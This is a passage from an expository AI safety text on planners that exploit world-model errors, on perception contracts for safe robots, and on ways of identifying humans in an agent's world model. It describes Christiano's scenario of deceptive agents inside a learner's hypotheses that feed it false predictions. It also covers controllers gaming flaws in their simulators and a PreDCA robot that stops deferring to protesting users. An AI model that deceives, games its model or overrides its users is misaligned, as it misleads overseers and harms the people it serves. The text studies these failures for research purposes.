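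In the first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could read the network's hidden state, which made such tricks easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes this as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

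To make the model harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to its predictions, using a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller nearly always survived to the end in the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. At 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the model. Scores varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 in the real game at 1.15. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the player did, so part of the controller's failure there came from having no fireballs to learn from, rather than from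 clever exploitation of the model. Choosing the temperature by the scores inside the model would have meant picking the worst one. Finding the best one took trials in the real game, which are harmless in Doom but might not be with a robot that can injure someone.

More recent world models have the same weakness. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners on three published models. In one task, an agent must go through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those. It normally does this for 30 rounds. On 148 problems, Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round. The plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal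 kept falling.

They found that after 10 rounds of search, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six it failed on at most 8%, so a planner doesn't always heavily exploit its model's errors.

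In the task with the wall, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a fault in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the pictures, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. It therefore predicted that an action would move the agent's position half as far as it really did, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Given one plan that fails and one that succeeds, the model's predicted cost would identify the failing plan about 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

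Several remedies help. Correcting the positions and retraining raised success from 39% to 82%. Tian and colleagues also trained a small network to infer the action that links two successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. This raised success to 76% without changing the world model. But it brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost problems, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped less, because some bad plans combine ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicts.

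Another remedy is to train the model on the planner's own plans. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that planners drive a model into states that were rare in its training data. It proposes carrying out those plans, recording what happens and adding the results to that data. This corrects the errors that those plans exposed, but planning with the retrained model may expose others. Someone also has to carry out the bad plans, preferably in a simulator.

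An agent can also look again after a few steps and make a new plan. In the task with the wall, making a second plan raised the success rate to 88%, with each search limited to 10 rounds. Replanning works well when the first mistake is recoverable, but it wouldn't help if the robot had already spilled a kettle over Ada.

### Dividing the proof between perception and control

Engineers of cars and aircraft also divide safety arguments into parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component comes with a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this method for systems with learned perception. Engineers verify each component separately, then check that each component's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the next.

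Suppose Ada is standing in a hospital corridor and a delivery robot is driving towards her.

- Perception guarantees that in normal light the estimated distance to a person is within 1 m of the true distance.
- The controller guarantees that the robot starts to brake when the estimate falls to 6 m, and that it stops within 3 m.

When the estimate reaches 6 m, Ada's true distance is between 5 m and 7 m. The robot travels at most 3 m more, so at least 2 m remain. This holds for every error within the bound, regardless of how the perception network works. The argument assumes that Ada stands still. If she walks towards the robot at 1 m per second during the two seconds it takes to stop, she covers those 2 m.

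The proof doesn't apply if the network fails to detect Ada, because there is no estimate to compare with the true distance. The robot keeps driving, since it never gets an estimate of 6 m or less. Making it stop whenever it has no estimate wouldn't solve this, because an empty corridor also produces no estimate and the robot would never move.

In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) studied a rule that stops a robot when a person's sideways distance from it is small, however far ahead the person is. The sideways distance is never more than the full distance, so if the positions are accurate, the rule can't miss a person who is too close. Given hand-annotated positions from pedestrian videos, it missed none of 73,026 dangerous events, although at least two-thirds of its stops were unnecessary.

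The next test used positions from a neural network that detects people in the videos. The network found only 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another, and the robot proceeded when it had no estimate. With a danger threshold of half a metre, the rule missed 39% of the dangerous moments in the first scene and 71% in the second. When the network did find someone, the position was typically within about 0.6 m, so missed detections caused more of the missed danger than inaccurate positions did. The robots were simulated and the cameras were mounted high up, where this network performs poorly, so the percentages don't apply to a robot with its own camera. But they illustrate that a correct proof about the controller may provide little assurance of safety when the perception system fails to detect people.

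### Perception contracts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give a precise form of the promise that perception makes. A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates that perception may return in that state. In the corridor, M(x) contains every distance within 1 m of x. The contract must satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the estimate that perception actually returns is in M(x).
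- Correctness: the system meets its safety requirement even if the controller receives an arbitrary estimate from M(x) at each step.

The system meets its requirement if both conditions hold and the states considered include every state it can reach. Widening M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy and correctness harder. For example, if the error in the corridor could be 3 m, Ada might be only 3 m away when the robot started to brake, leaving no margin.

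Engineers can establish correctness by calculation, because they have equations for how the robot or aircraft moves. They can't do the same for conformance, since large perception networks are beyond the reach of current verification tools. They sample states and lighting conditions instead, and count how often the estimate is in M(x). If a fraction p̂ of n samples conform, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate p satisfies

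p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Li and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that lands by camera. They needed about 34,500 samples to estimate the conformance rate to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. They took 40,000, and 92.4% conformed. Their algorithm also searched for lighting conditions in which it could prove the landing safe. It excluded some that looked harmless, such as near-normal light with the sun at an angle that caused glare on the runway. In simulation, all 30 landings under the approved conditions were safe, and 8 of 10 under the excluded conditions failed.

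The method is good at finding dangerous conditions. But the theorem requires every estimate to conform, and only 92.4% did. Even if each estimate independently had a 99% chance of conforming, all the estimates in a run of 100 would conform only 37% of the time. The 30 safe landings suggest that a single bad estimate is often harmless, but the proof doesn't establish when.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use contracts while a car is driving. Their method works out which true states could have produced each estimate, and the car acts as if the most dangerous of them were the real one. They prove that this keeps the car safe as long as perception conforms to the contract. In a driving simulator, 45 of 54 scenarios ended in a collision or a lane departure without the method. The method made 33 of those 45 safe, and those runs took only 2.8%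 longer on average than runs with perfect perception. In the other 12, they found that perception had not conformed to the contract.

### Where the bounds lapse

Conformal prediction is another way to bound a network's errors without understanding the network. Engineers sort N measured errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The next error will be no larger than that with probability at least 1 − α, provided the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error, and it holds with probability at least 95%.

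*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses such bounds to calculate every state a system could reach. The bound has to hold for an entire run. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide α among the steps, but a run of 100 steps with α = 0.05 then allows each step only 0.0005. That requires at least 1,999 measured runs and gives a very loose bound. Geng and colleagues get tighter bounds by dividing the possible states into regions, each with its own bound, because a camera image, for instance, may be sharp at low speed but blurred at high speed.

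Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that a conformal bound on the positions of detected objects does not cover objects the detector misses. Engineers can instead calibrate the detector's confidence threshold, the score above which it reports an object, to limit the expected fraction of objects missed. Taylor and colleagues did this on clear days with a limit of 20%. With the same threshold at night, the detector missed between 28% and 36% of objects, because images taken at night are not exchangeable with images taken on clear days. Recalibrating at night brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Even when the limit holds, a detector that may miss a fifth of all objects on average is a poor basis for a proof about Ada.

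A weaker proof can treat missed detections as events with a probability. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) estimates a range for the probability of detection in each region of states and derives a conservative estimate of the whole system's safety. Suppose the delivery robot has five chances to detect Ada while it can still stop in time, and each succeeds with probability 0.8. If the chances are independent, it misses her all five times with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. If it misses her because her coat is the colour of the wall, it will probably miss her every time, and the probability of five misses could be close to 0.2. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate summary of perception for each set of conditions and bounds the error probability as conditions vary, but this still requires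 representative data for each set.

Many published guarantees omit their assumptions about perception. The survey *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) found that explicit assumptions about perception are less common in safety guarantees than in guarantees of feasibility or performance. Without them, a reader may not learn that a safety guarantee holds only if the system detects people.

Contracts are also harder to establish for an agent that plans by open-ended search. The landing aircraft follows a fixed approach path, so engineers know roughly which states to sample. A planner may choose states that nobody sampled, especially if perception errors there make its plans look good. The agent may also keep learning. *My AGI Threat Model* describes an agent whose world model, planner and learned value function all keep changing after deployment, because otherwise it couldn't use a new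 idea from a conversation. Engineers would have to measure conformance again as the agent changed.

### A world model that contains agents

The errors discussed so far were accidents of data or training. The factored argument also assumes that nothing inside the world model is trying to influence the planner. That assumption could fail if training produces a network containing a subsystem with its own goal, but a stranger version of the problem arises even for an ideal learner.

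Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), as Hibbard's prior does, so a program 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI drops the programs that don't fit what it has observed and plans with the weighted predictions of the rest. Some of these programs may contain agents, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that such agents would have an incentive to appear to share the learner's aims.

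Paul Christiano described in 2016 how this might happen with simplicity-weighted programs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes.
2. Some of the beings realise that learners elsewhere use simplicity-weighted predictions to make important decisions, and they want to influence those decisions.
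3. They choose a place in their universe that a short program could easily read, and write there exactly what such a learner has observed so far.
4. The program "simulate these laws and read that place" then fits all of the learner's observations. If it is shorter than the honest description of the learner's world, it gets more weight.
5. When an important decision comes up, the beings write something false, and the learner acts on it.

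The honest program may not be shorter, even though it doesn't need an extra universe. It still has to simulate a universe and then locate the learner's camera in it, which might take a very long address, whereas the beings can pick a place with a short one.

A critic can reply that the beings' program is longer than it first appears. There may be a huge number of learners to deceive, and each needs its own record. If the beings divided their effort evenly among a billion learners, the program would need about 30 extra bits to select one learner's record, which would cut its weight by a factor of a billion. A defender can answer that the beings would concentrate on the few learners with the most important decisions. This dispute is unresolved because nobody knows how to calculate the lengths of the two programs.

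A program also loses weight when it makes false predictions. Suppose the beings' program has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one, and it gives a probability of 0.01 to something that happens, while the honest program gives it 0.99. The ratio drops to about 10 to 1. After a second such mistake it is about 1 to 10, so the learner mostly follows the honest program. This strongly limits repeated deception, but one false prediction could be enough if the decision is irreversible. Some false predictions are also never discovered. If the beings' program predicts that closing the window will kill Ada, the robot leaves it open and never finds out that the prediction was false. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar loss of feedback in another problem, where an agent never tries an action because it wrongly concludes that the action is bad. The honest program may also be missing from the learner's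 hypotheses, because, as they note, a real agent is smaller than the world it belongs to and so can't include the full truth about that world among its hypotheses.

The best practical reply to Christiano's scenario is that no real system learns this way. No computer can run AIXI, and a neural network has far too little capacity to simulate a universe in which civilisations evolve. A prior that penalised running time as well as length would give such programs almost no weight. The scenario is therefore very unlikely for Ada's robot. It is a better objection to proofs about ideal learners, such as Hibbard's proof for a learner that never acts. That proof rules out deception by the learner, but not by agents inside the program the learner reports. PreDCA, a proposal for finding humans in a world model, includes a filter for hypotheses of this kind.

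The practical reply doesn't rule out a small agent inside a trained network, because such an agent would need far less computation than a simulated civilisation. If the agent distorted only the forecasts for a decision it cared about, the network's average error would be tiny, like that of the model with 100 worthless plans.

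## Ways of finding the humans in a world model

A preference-based goal works only if some rule connects the people it refers to with something in the agent's world model. In the example of Ada's house, the robot served her because it labelled her correctly, which we assumed. To supply such a rule, designers could give the robot a list of people, reserve an input for the human's actions, have the robot search its model for agents, or train it to recognise humans. Each rule requires something different of the model.

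### A list of names

Hibbard's acting agent averages the ratings of a set of people that he calls D₀, "an explicit list compiled by" the agent's designers. The list contains the humans in the environment when the designers create the acting agent.

He fixes the list at that moment because the actor could otherwise raise its utility by creating people who are easy to please. Ignoring the curve he applies to the ratings, suppose Ada rates a future at 0.6 and Ben at 0.5, for an average of 0.55. If people born later also counted, the actor could create eight people who rate everything at 1. The average would rise to (0.6 + 0.5 + 8 × 1) / 10 = 0.91, although nothing had improved for Ada or Ben. With a fixed list, the average stays at 0.55.

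The drawback is that a child born the next day never counts. Hibbard therefore asks whether the actor should update the list from time to time, adding those whom the existing members judge by consensus to be human. If consensus means unanimity, one member can keep a newborn off the list. If it means a majority, errors can accumulate, because anything wrongly admitted can vote at the next update.

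A list also assumes that the model contains a separate structure for each person and that somebody can match each name to its structure. Hibbard doesn't explain how to do this matching. His learned model is a program with unlabelled internal states, and the variables that describe Ada may also describe her chair. But his formulas refer to what person d experiences in a modelled future, so the actor must already be able to tell which part of the model is d.

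His design offers a partial answer. The actor questions the modelled people through the same channel that the surrogate agents used to talk with the real ones. If one surrogate always talked with Ada, the actor can send its question through that channel in the model and treat the reply as hers. But this method picks out whoever answers, so if Ben usually answered for Ada, the modelled reply will probably be Ben's.

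### A reserved input for the human

Assistance games build such a channel into their definition. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what earns it. The game has these parts:

- a set of states s
- a set of actions a_H for the human and a set of actions a_R for the robot
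- the probability P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) of each next state
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive, where θ stands for what the human wants
- a starting probability for each state and each θ, and a discount factor for later rewards

The human knows θ. The robot has only a probability for each possible θ, which it revises as it watches the human act.

Suppose Ada wants either warmth or fresh air, and the robot gives each a probability of 0.5. She would pull up her blanket with probability 0.8 if she wanted warmth and 0.2 if she wanted air. When she pulls it up, the robot's probability that she wants warmth rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and it closes the window. Since Ada benefits when the robot knows what she wants, she may also do things just to inform it, such as pointing at the window.

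Assuming that the human knows θ also makes the game easier to solve. At each step, an earlier method chose a rule that gave the human's action for every possible θ. With 5 actions and 10 values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this growth by using the fact that the human has full information.

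The game needs no method for finding the human, because a_H is the human's action by definition. This assumes the model has a variable that holds the human's actions and nothing else. In a video game, engineers can wire that variable to the player's controller. Ada's robot has only cameras and microphones, so it must work out that the moving shape is a hand, that the hand is Ada's, and that she pulled up the blanket herself. A system that learns values from behaviour may therefore have to locate the humans in its environment first. Theorists sometimes acknowledge this problem and set it aside to keep their models simple.

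### Which programs is the universe running?

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a method called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) that needs neither names nor a reserved input. It treats a person as a program, meaning a rule that turns what the person sees and hears into what the person does, and looks for such programs in the robot's model of the universe.

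The search relies on a theory that Kosoy and Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* to correct a fault in agents like AIXI. Such an agent predicts its own observations, so each of its hypotheses must combine the laws of physics with rules for translating physics into camera pixels. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy illustrates the fault with the example of a towel thrown over the camera. The agent takes seriously the possibility that physics changes whenever every pixel is black, because this rule is a short addition to its hypothesis. Described in terms of particles, though, a towel covering one particular camera is a very complicated event, and physicists would not expect the laws of nature to depend on it.

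Kosoy's agent instead describes the universe from the outside and searches that description for places where its own source code is running. It expects to observe whatever inputs the code receives there.

The agent uses a calculation called the bridge transform to decide whether a program is running. Roughly, the calculation tests whether the physical world would be different if the program had a different output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp will be on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.3 if it is 0. The two distributions share 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", an overlap of 0.4, so the program is running with probability at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the lamp and everything else behaved identically in both cases, the overlap would be 1 and there would be no evidence that the program was running. There is strong evidence that the program describing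 Ada is running, since her house would look very different if she responded differently to what happened in it.

The test gives only a lower bound on the set of programs that are running because, as Kosoy and Appel explain, a more detailed look at the universe might always reveal small features that depend on further programs. The agent can therefore establish that a program is running, but it can never rule out that other programs are running too.

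Defining people as programs helps when the robot's model of physics changes. Kosoy and Appel attach value to the computations that physical processes carry out, rather than to the processes themselves. A robot that replaced atoms with quantum fields in its model could search the new physics for the same program, so Ada would not disappear from the model as carbon did from the diamond maker's.

The theory also had an odd consequence, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, a goal can't count running an additional program as a loss. For an agent that cares only about itself, death must then be the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel point out that people seem to have preferences that violate the principle, since we can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. If Ada had such a preference, a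 robot bound by the principle couldn't represent it. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research, reports a seemingly satisfactory solution.

### Measuring intelligence in bits

Most of the programs in Ada's house are not agents. PreDCA separates agents from other programs by how well each one achieves some goal:

g = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well).

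If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the program, the program's intelligence for that goal is 10 bits. If half of them do, it is 1 bit. The random draw favours simple policies, so a policy that takes ℓ bits to describe is drawn with a probability of about 2^(−ℓ).

The same measure can be used to infer what the agent wants. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), a simplified version of PreDCA by three participants in a research training programme, gives each candidate goal a weight of roughly 2^(g − K), where K is the number of bits needed to describe the goal. Suppose Ada's behaviour takes 30 bits to describe, which keeps the numbers small, and consider three candidates:

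| Candidate goal | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Ada warm | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Do exactly what Ada does | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Keep Ada cold | 0 | 8 | −8 |

Only about one random policy in a million keeps Ada as warm as she keeps herself, so the goal of keeping her warm gets 20 bits. The goal of doing exactly what she does gets 30 bits, since no other policy satisfies it, but it also takes 30 bits to describe. Nearly every random policy is at least as good as Ada at keeping her cold, so that goal gets almost no bits. The goal of keeping her warm ends up with 2¹² = 4,096 times the weight of the goal of doing exactly what she does.

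Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations can't separate an agent's goals from its mistakes. The measure gets around this theorem by also assuming that agents are good at getting what they want, but that assumption can mislead. If Ada wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every evening, nearly any random policy avoids cigarettes as well as she does. The measure would therefore rate smoking as a much more likely goal for her than quitting. *Finding Goals in the World Model* acknowledges that people may score very low on the goals they would endorse, but considers this less likely and leaves the question to experiment.

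### How PreDCA chooses whom to serve

For each hypothesis about the universe, the robot looks for its own precursors, which are agents that could have followed some policy that prevented its program from ever running. The engineers are precursors, and so is Ada if she switched the robot on. Her cat may be one too, because it could have chewed through the power cable. Agents whose existence depends on what the robot does can't qualify, so the robot gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please.

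This definition has a gap when a hypothesis already implies that an engineer built the robot. Supposing that she didn't build it then contradicts the hypothesis, and the theory's usual method gives no sensible answer. Kosoy suggests using a slightly vaguer version of the hypothesis that leaves the engineer's choice open.

The robot then discards the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation run by beings like those in Christiano's scenario. Otherwise it decides which precursors are human based on their intelligence, the computing resources they need and perhaps a rough model from neuroscience.

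To identify one user, Kosoy proposes choosing the agent that is causally nearest to the robot. Suppose the robot imagines showing one of eight symbols at random on its display. If Ada can see the display clearly, her observations carry all 3 bits of information about which one it was. The robot then senses her next action two seconds after the symbol appeared. An engineer who follows the robot on a remote dashboard might take two minutes to complete the same loop. If the robot sets a two-second limit, only Ada qualifies. If Ben is sitting beside her, they are about equally near, and the robot picks the one whose signals carry more information.

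Nearness depends on cause and effect, so using it doesn't require a label for Ada. But it may pick out the wrong person. If Ben sets up the robot as a present for Ada, he is the nearest agent when it starts. If the factory has already run the same program, a technician may have been even nearer.

Finally, the robot infers the goals of the people it has chosen and combines these goals across its hypotheses, for instance by weighting each hypothesis by its probability. It uses the goals people had before it could influence them, so it can't gain anything by changing Ada's preferences.

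Kosoy is concerned that the definition of a precursor may have major conceptual gaps. She also has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. Building one would require knowledge from outside computer science. Once the robot is confident that it has identified the right people, it will stop deferring to them, except where the goal it inferred requires it to. If it has confidently chosen Ben, Ada's protests will matter only as far as Ben's goals give them weight. Kosoy thinks good tools for inspecting the robot's model would reduce this last concern.

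*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a successor, Physicalist Superimitation, which is also still informal. In this proposal, an AI starts up in a room with its user, so that the two form a short, tight causal loop. The simplest version discards every hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user. If Ada and Ben are both watching when the robot starts, this version might discard the true hypothesis, which could be a serious problem.

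The overview also discusses where to draw the boundary of a person. Ada's inputs might be the light on her retinas or the signals that reach her cortex, and her outputs might include her inner monologue as well as her movements. If engineers attach sensors to her muscles, the AI might learn to refer to the sensors. Kosoy hopes that a theory of which computations are agents will settle these boundaries, but she doesn't know what it would imply for real humans.

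### A simpler version for neural networks

*Finding Goals in the World Model* keeps the measure of intelligence but replaces most of the surrounding theory with machine learning. Engineers first train a world model only to predict observations. One program finds agents in it, another recognises the operator among them, and a third infers the operator's goal from the operator's policy. The engineers then attach a planner that pursues this goal. The design is factored from the start, and it computes the goal from a learned model, as in Hibbard's work.

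Finding the agents is the difficult part. To calculate g, the engineers must remove the operator's policy from the world model, put random policies in its place and see how well they do. In Kosoy's theory, the bridge transform provides the programs, but nobody knows how to list the programs in a neural network. The engineers could try every sub-network or every pair of regions in the network's activations, but there are far too many to search without shortcuts. The three researchers ran the calculation on a toy agent with very few possible goals, policies and environments.

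The choice of starting point raises another problem. If every test starts from the present, an agent that is about to die will score badly whatever it does. Starting at the agent's birth instead requires someone to decide when the agent was born.

All three said their views had changed. One had previously thought the risk of learned parts developing their own aims was secondary, but now saw it as the main problem with the approach. Another now doubted that systems with this architecture would reach general intelligence. The third still thought that separate parts might make a system easier to align, but now expected this to be harder to achieve and wanted more experiments.

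### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by a DeepMind team that included Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, looks for agents by experiment. It defines them, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

Its main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, the floor is icy so it may slip, and there is usually cheese at one end. When the experimenter starts usually putting the cheese at the other end, the mouse changes direction. Making the ice more slippery may also change what it does. The experimenter then stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Unlike the mouse, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly does not adapt to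 changes, since it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

An experimenter could run such tests inside a world model, where changing the ice or the cheese is easy. The model must first contain the right variables to change, and the team acknowledges that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. One commenter objected that real experimenters often can't intervene on the rules that govern a system, and can only form beliefs about them. He also noted that a person can change policy after a single event, whereas the method treats policies as fixed during each interaction. Even if these problems were solved, the definition would fit both the mouse and Ada, so it can't pick out the humans by itself.

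### A learned concept of "human"

Designers could train the robot to recognise humans from many labelled examples instead of having to search for agents. This assumes that the distinctions in its model separate humans from everything else, including in cases unlike the examples. With more examples, the result depends less on the learning method's own tendencies, and with an astronomically large set one could look up every case. Real training sets are much smaller, and the detector that Taiwo and Ekechi tested often missed even ordinary pedestrians.

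*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that training data made up only of objective questions can't settle strange cases, however many examples it contains, because people's values affect how they extend their concepts. For example, a million photographs labelled "human" or "not human" don't settle whether the robot should serve a detailed simulation of Ada's brain. The robot's problem is circular, because it needs the concept of a human to find out whose values to learn, and it needs those values to extend the concept. Hibbard's consensus rule avoids this circularity by letting people already on the list decide new cases.

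The robot's world model may also already contain a concept of its operator. A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* asked why designers who could find agents in a network would need a formula, since they could see which representation of an agent becomes active when the robot talks to its operator and direct the goal at that. The reply was that the formula should require less understanding of the network. It measures only how competent a computation is, so it could find Ada even if the model represented her in a form no person would recognise.

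Another commenter gave a reason to keep the goal attached to the learned concept instead of extracting a utility function once. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that Ada would like to move to the sunny bedroom. Moving her is worth 100 if she would like it and −100 if she wouldn't, and leaving her in her current room is worth 0. Moving her without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

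- If the goal refers to what Ada actually wants, asking first is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so the robot asks.
- If the goal is the robot's present average, moving her is worth 20 whatever she answers. Asking and then obeying is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12, so the robot moves her without asking.

A goal attached to the concept can improve as the robot learns more about Ada. But the goal will also change if the concept changes in other ways, so designers would have to keep checking it.

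A third commenter thought accuracy was the wrong standard for a model of a person, and that people should have a say in how an AI represents them. The most predictive model of Ada might treat her smoking as something she wants, while she regards it as a weakness. To take her view into account, the robot would have to use what it learns about her preferences to revise its choice of model. Neither he nor the post's writers knew how to formalise this.

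### Five test cases

The rules disagree about cases that most people would find easy:

| Case | List | Reserved input | Search for agents (PreDCA) | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Included if born before the list was made | Included if its movements supply the input | Low score, like many animals | Probably included if the examples contain infants |
| Sleeping person | Included | Lying still counts as an action | Found, but may not be the nearest agent | Probably included |
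| Chess program | Excluded | Included if it supplies the input | High score; classification must exclude it | Excluded |
| Company | Excluded | Included if its staff supply the input | High score; classification must exclude it | Probably excluded |
| Recording of Ada | Excluded if the matching is correct | Included if it plays into the input | Adds no new agent | Easily included if the classifier sees only pictures |

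Finding a person may not be enough to serve them, as the case of the infant shows. Hibbard's actor averages a modelled person's answers over the futures in which an answer arrives within a time limit. An infant never answers, so the formula divides zero by zero. An assistance game assumes that the human knows θ, so the robot would treat an infant's kicking as evidence from someone who knows what they want. Under PreDCA, an infant who cries for milk might score 3 bits, and a threshold low enough to include the infant would also include a great many animals. The causal definition handles this case better, because an infant who learns to cry less when crying stops bringing milk is adapting to the effects of its actions.

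If Ada is asleep in a freezing room, a robot with a reserved input sees her do nothing and may conclude that she is content. PreDCA can still find her, since her program includes how she would respond if somebody woke her. But if the robot starts while she sleeps, it has no causal loop with her and may identify somebody else instead. The causal definition's result depends on how long the experimenter watches, because Ada won't adapt to anything until morning.

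The chess program is a problem for measures of competence. If a random policy would match the program's results only once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, the program has 100 bits of intelligence for winning at chess. *Finding Goals in the World Model* lists chess programs, evolution and thermometers among those that might outscore humans at simpler goals. PreDCA has some protection, because a program that can only choose chess moves could hardly have prevented the robot from existing.

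That protection fails for the company that made the robot. The company is a precursor because the robot would not exist if the company had decided differently. It also adapts to the effects of its actions, may outperform any of its employees, and is made up entirely of humans. Causal nearness favours Ada if she sees the display before the company receives its data. Otherwise the robot depends on the classifier, for which Kosoy has no concrete plan.

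A recording of Ada looks and sounds like her, so a classifier trained on pictures may well accept it. The causal definition rejects it, since the recording plays the same way whatever happens in the room. In PreDCA, Kosoy and Appel expect a program to count as running when the physical state encodes its output. The recording encodes what Ada's program did on the day of filming, so it is further evidence of the same program, with the same preferences. It can't respond to the symbol on the robot's display, so it won't become the user. The talking image that Ada's grandson sent could respond to the symbol, and the robot would have to decide whether the program behind it was her grandson, somebody else or no person.

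## What misidentifying humans does to a preference-based goal

An identification error can distort a preference-based goal. The robot may count something that isn't a person, leave out somebody who is, or credit one person's actions to another. Even if it identifies the right person, it may misunderstand how she behaves, which can distort the preferences it infers just as badly.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the robot scores each plan p by the average rating of the people it counts:

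U(p) = (u₁(p) + u₂(p) + … + uₙ(p)) / n.

Here n is the number of people counted, and uᵢ(p) is person i's rating of the plan, from 0 to 1. A mistake about who is a person changes which ratings are in the sum, and a mistake about someone's behaviour changes the ratings themselves. The robot can make either mistake and still correctly predict everything the plan will physically do.

### Counting something that isn't a person

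Ada rates plan A at 0.9 and plan B at 0.3. If the robot counts only her, it chooses A. Now suppose its world model takes a character on the television for a second person in the room, who would rate A at 0 and B at 1. The averages become:

- plan A: (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45
- plan B: (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65

The robot chooses B, although the only real person in the room much prefers A.

The number of false people needed to change the robot's choice grows with the number of real people. Suppose n real people prefer A by an average of g, and k false people prefer B by an average of h. The robot chooses B if k × h > n × g. With ten real people, g = 0.6 and h = 1, six television characters produce a tie, and a seventh makes the robot choose B. A false person who is indifferent between the plans does no harm, because the order of the averages stays the same. The mannequin in Ada's corner therefore does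 no harm unless the model also gives it preferences.

### The dispute over smiling faces

The best-known argument about this error concerns an early proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) to make intelligent machines love all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more capable ones, as the values that reward and punish their behaviour.

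In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. If it did, and it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. It would mistake each one for a person and give it a top rating, and each would take far fewer resources to make than a happy human.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do.

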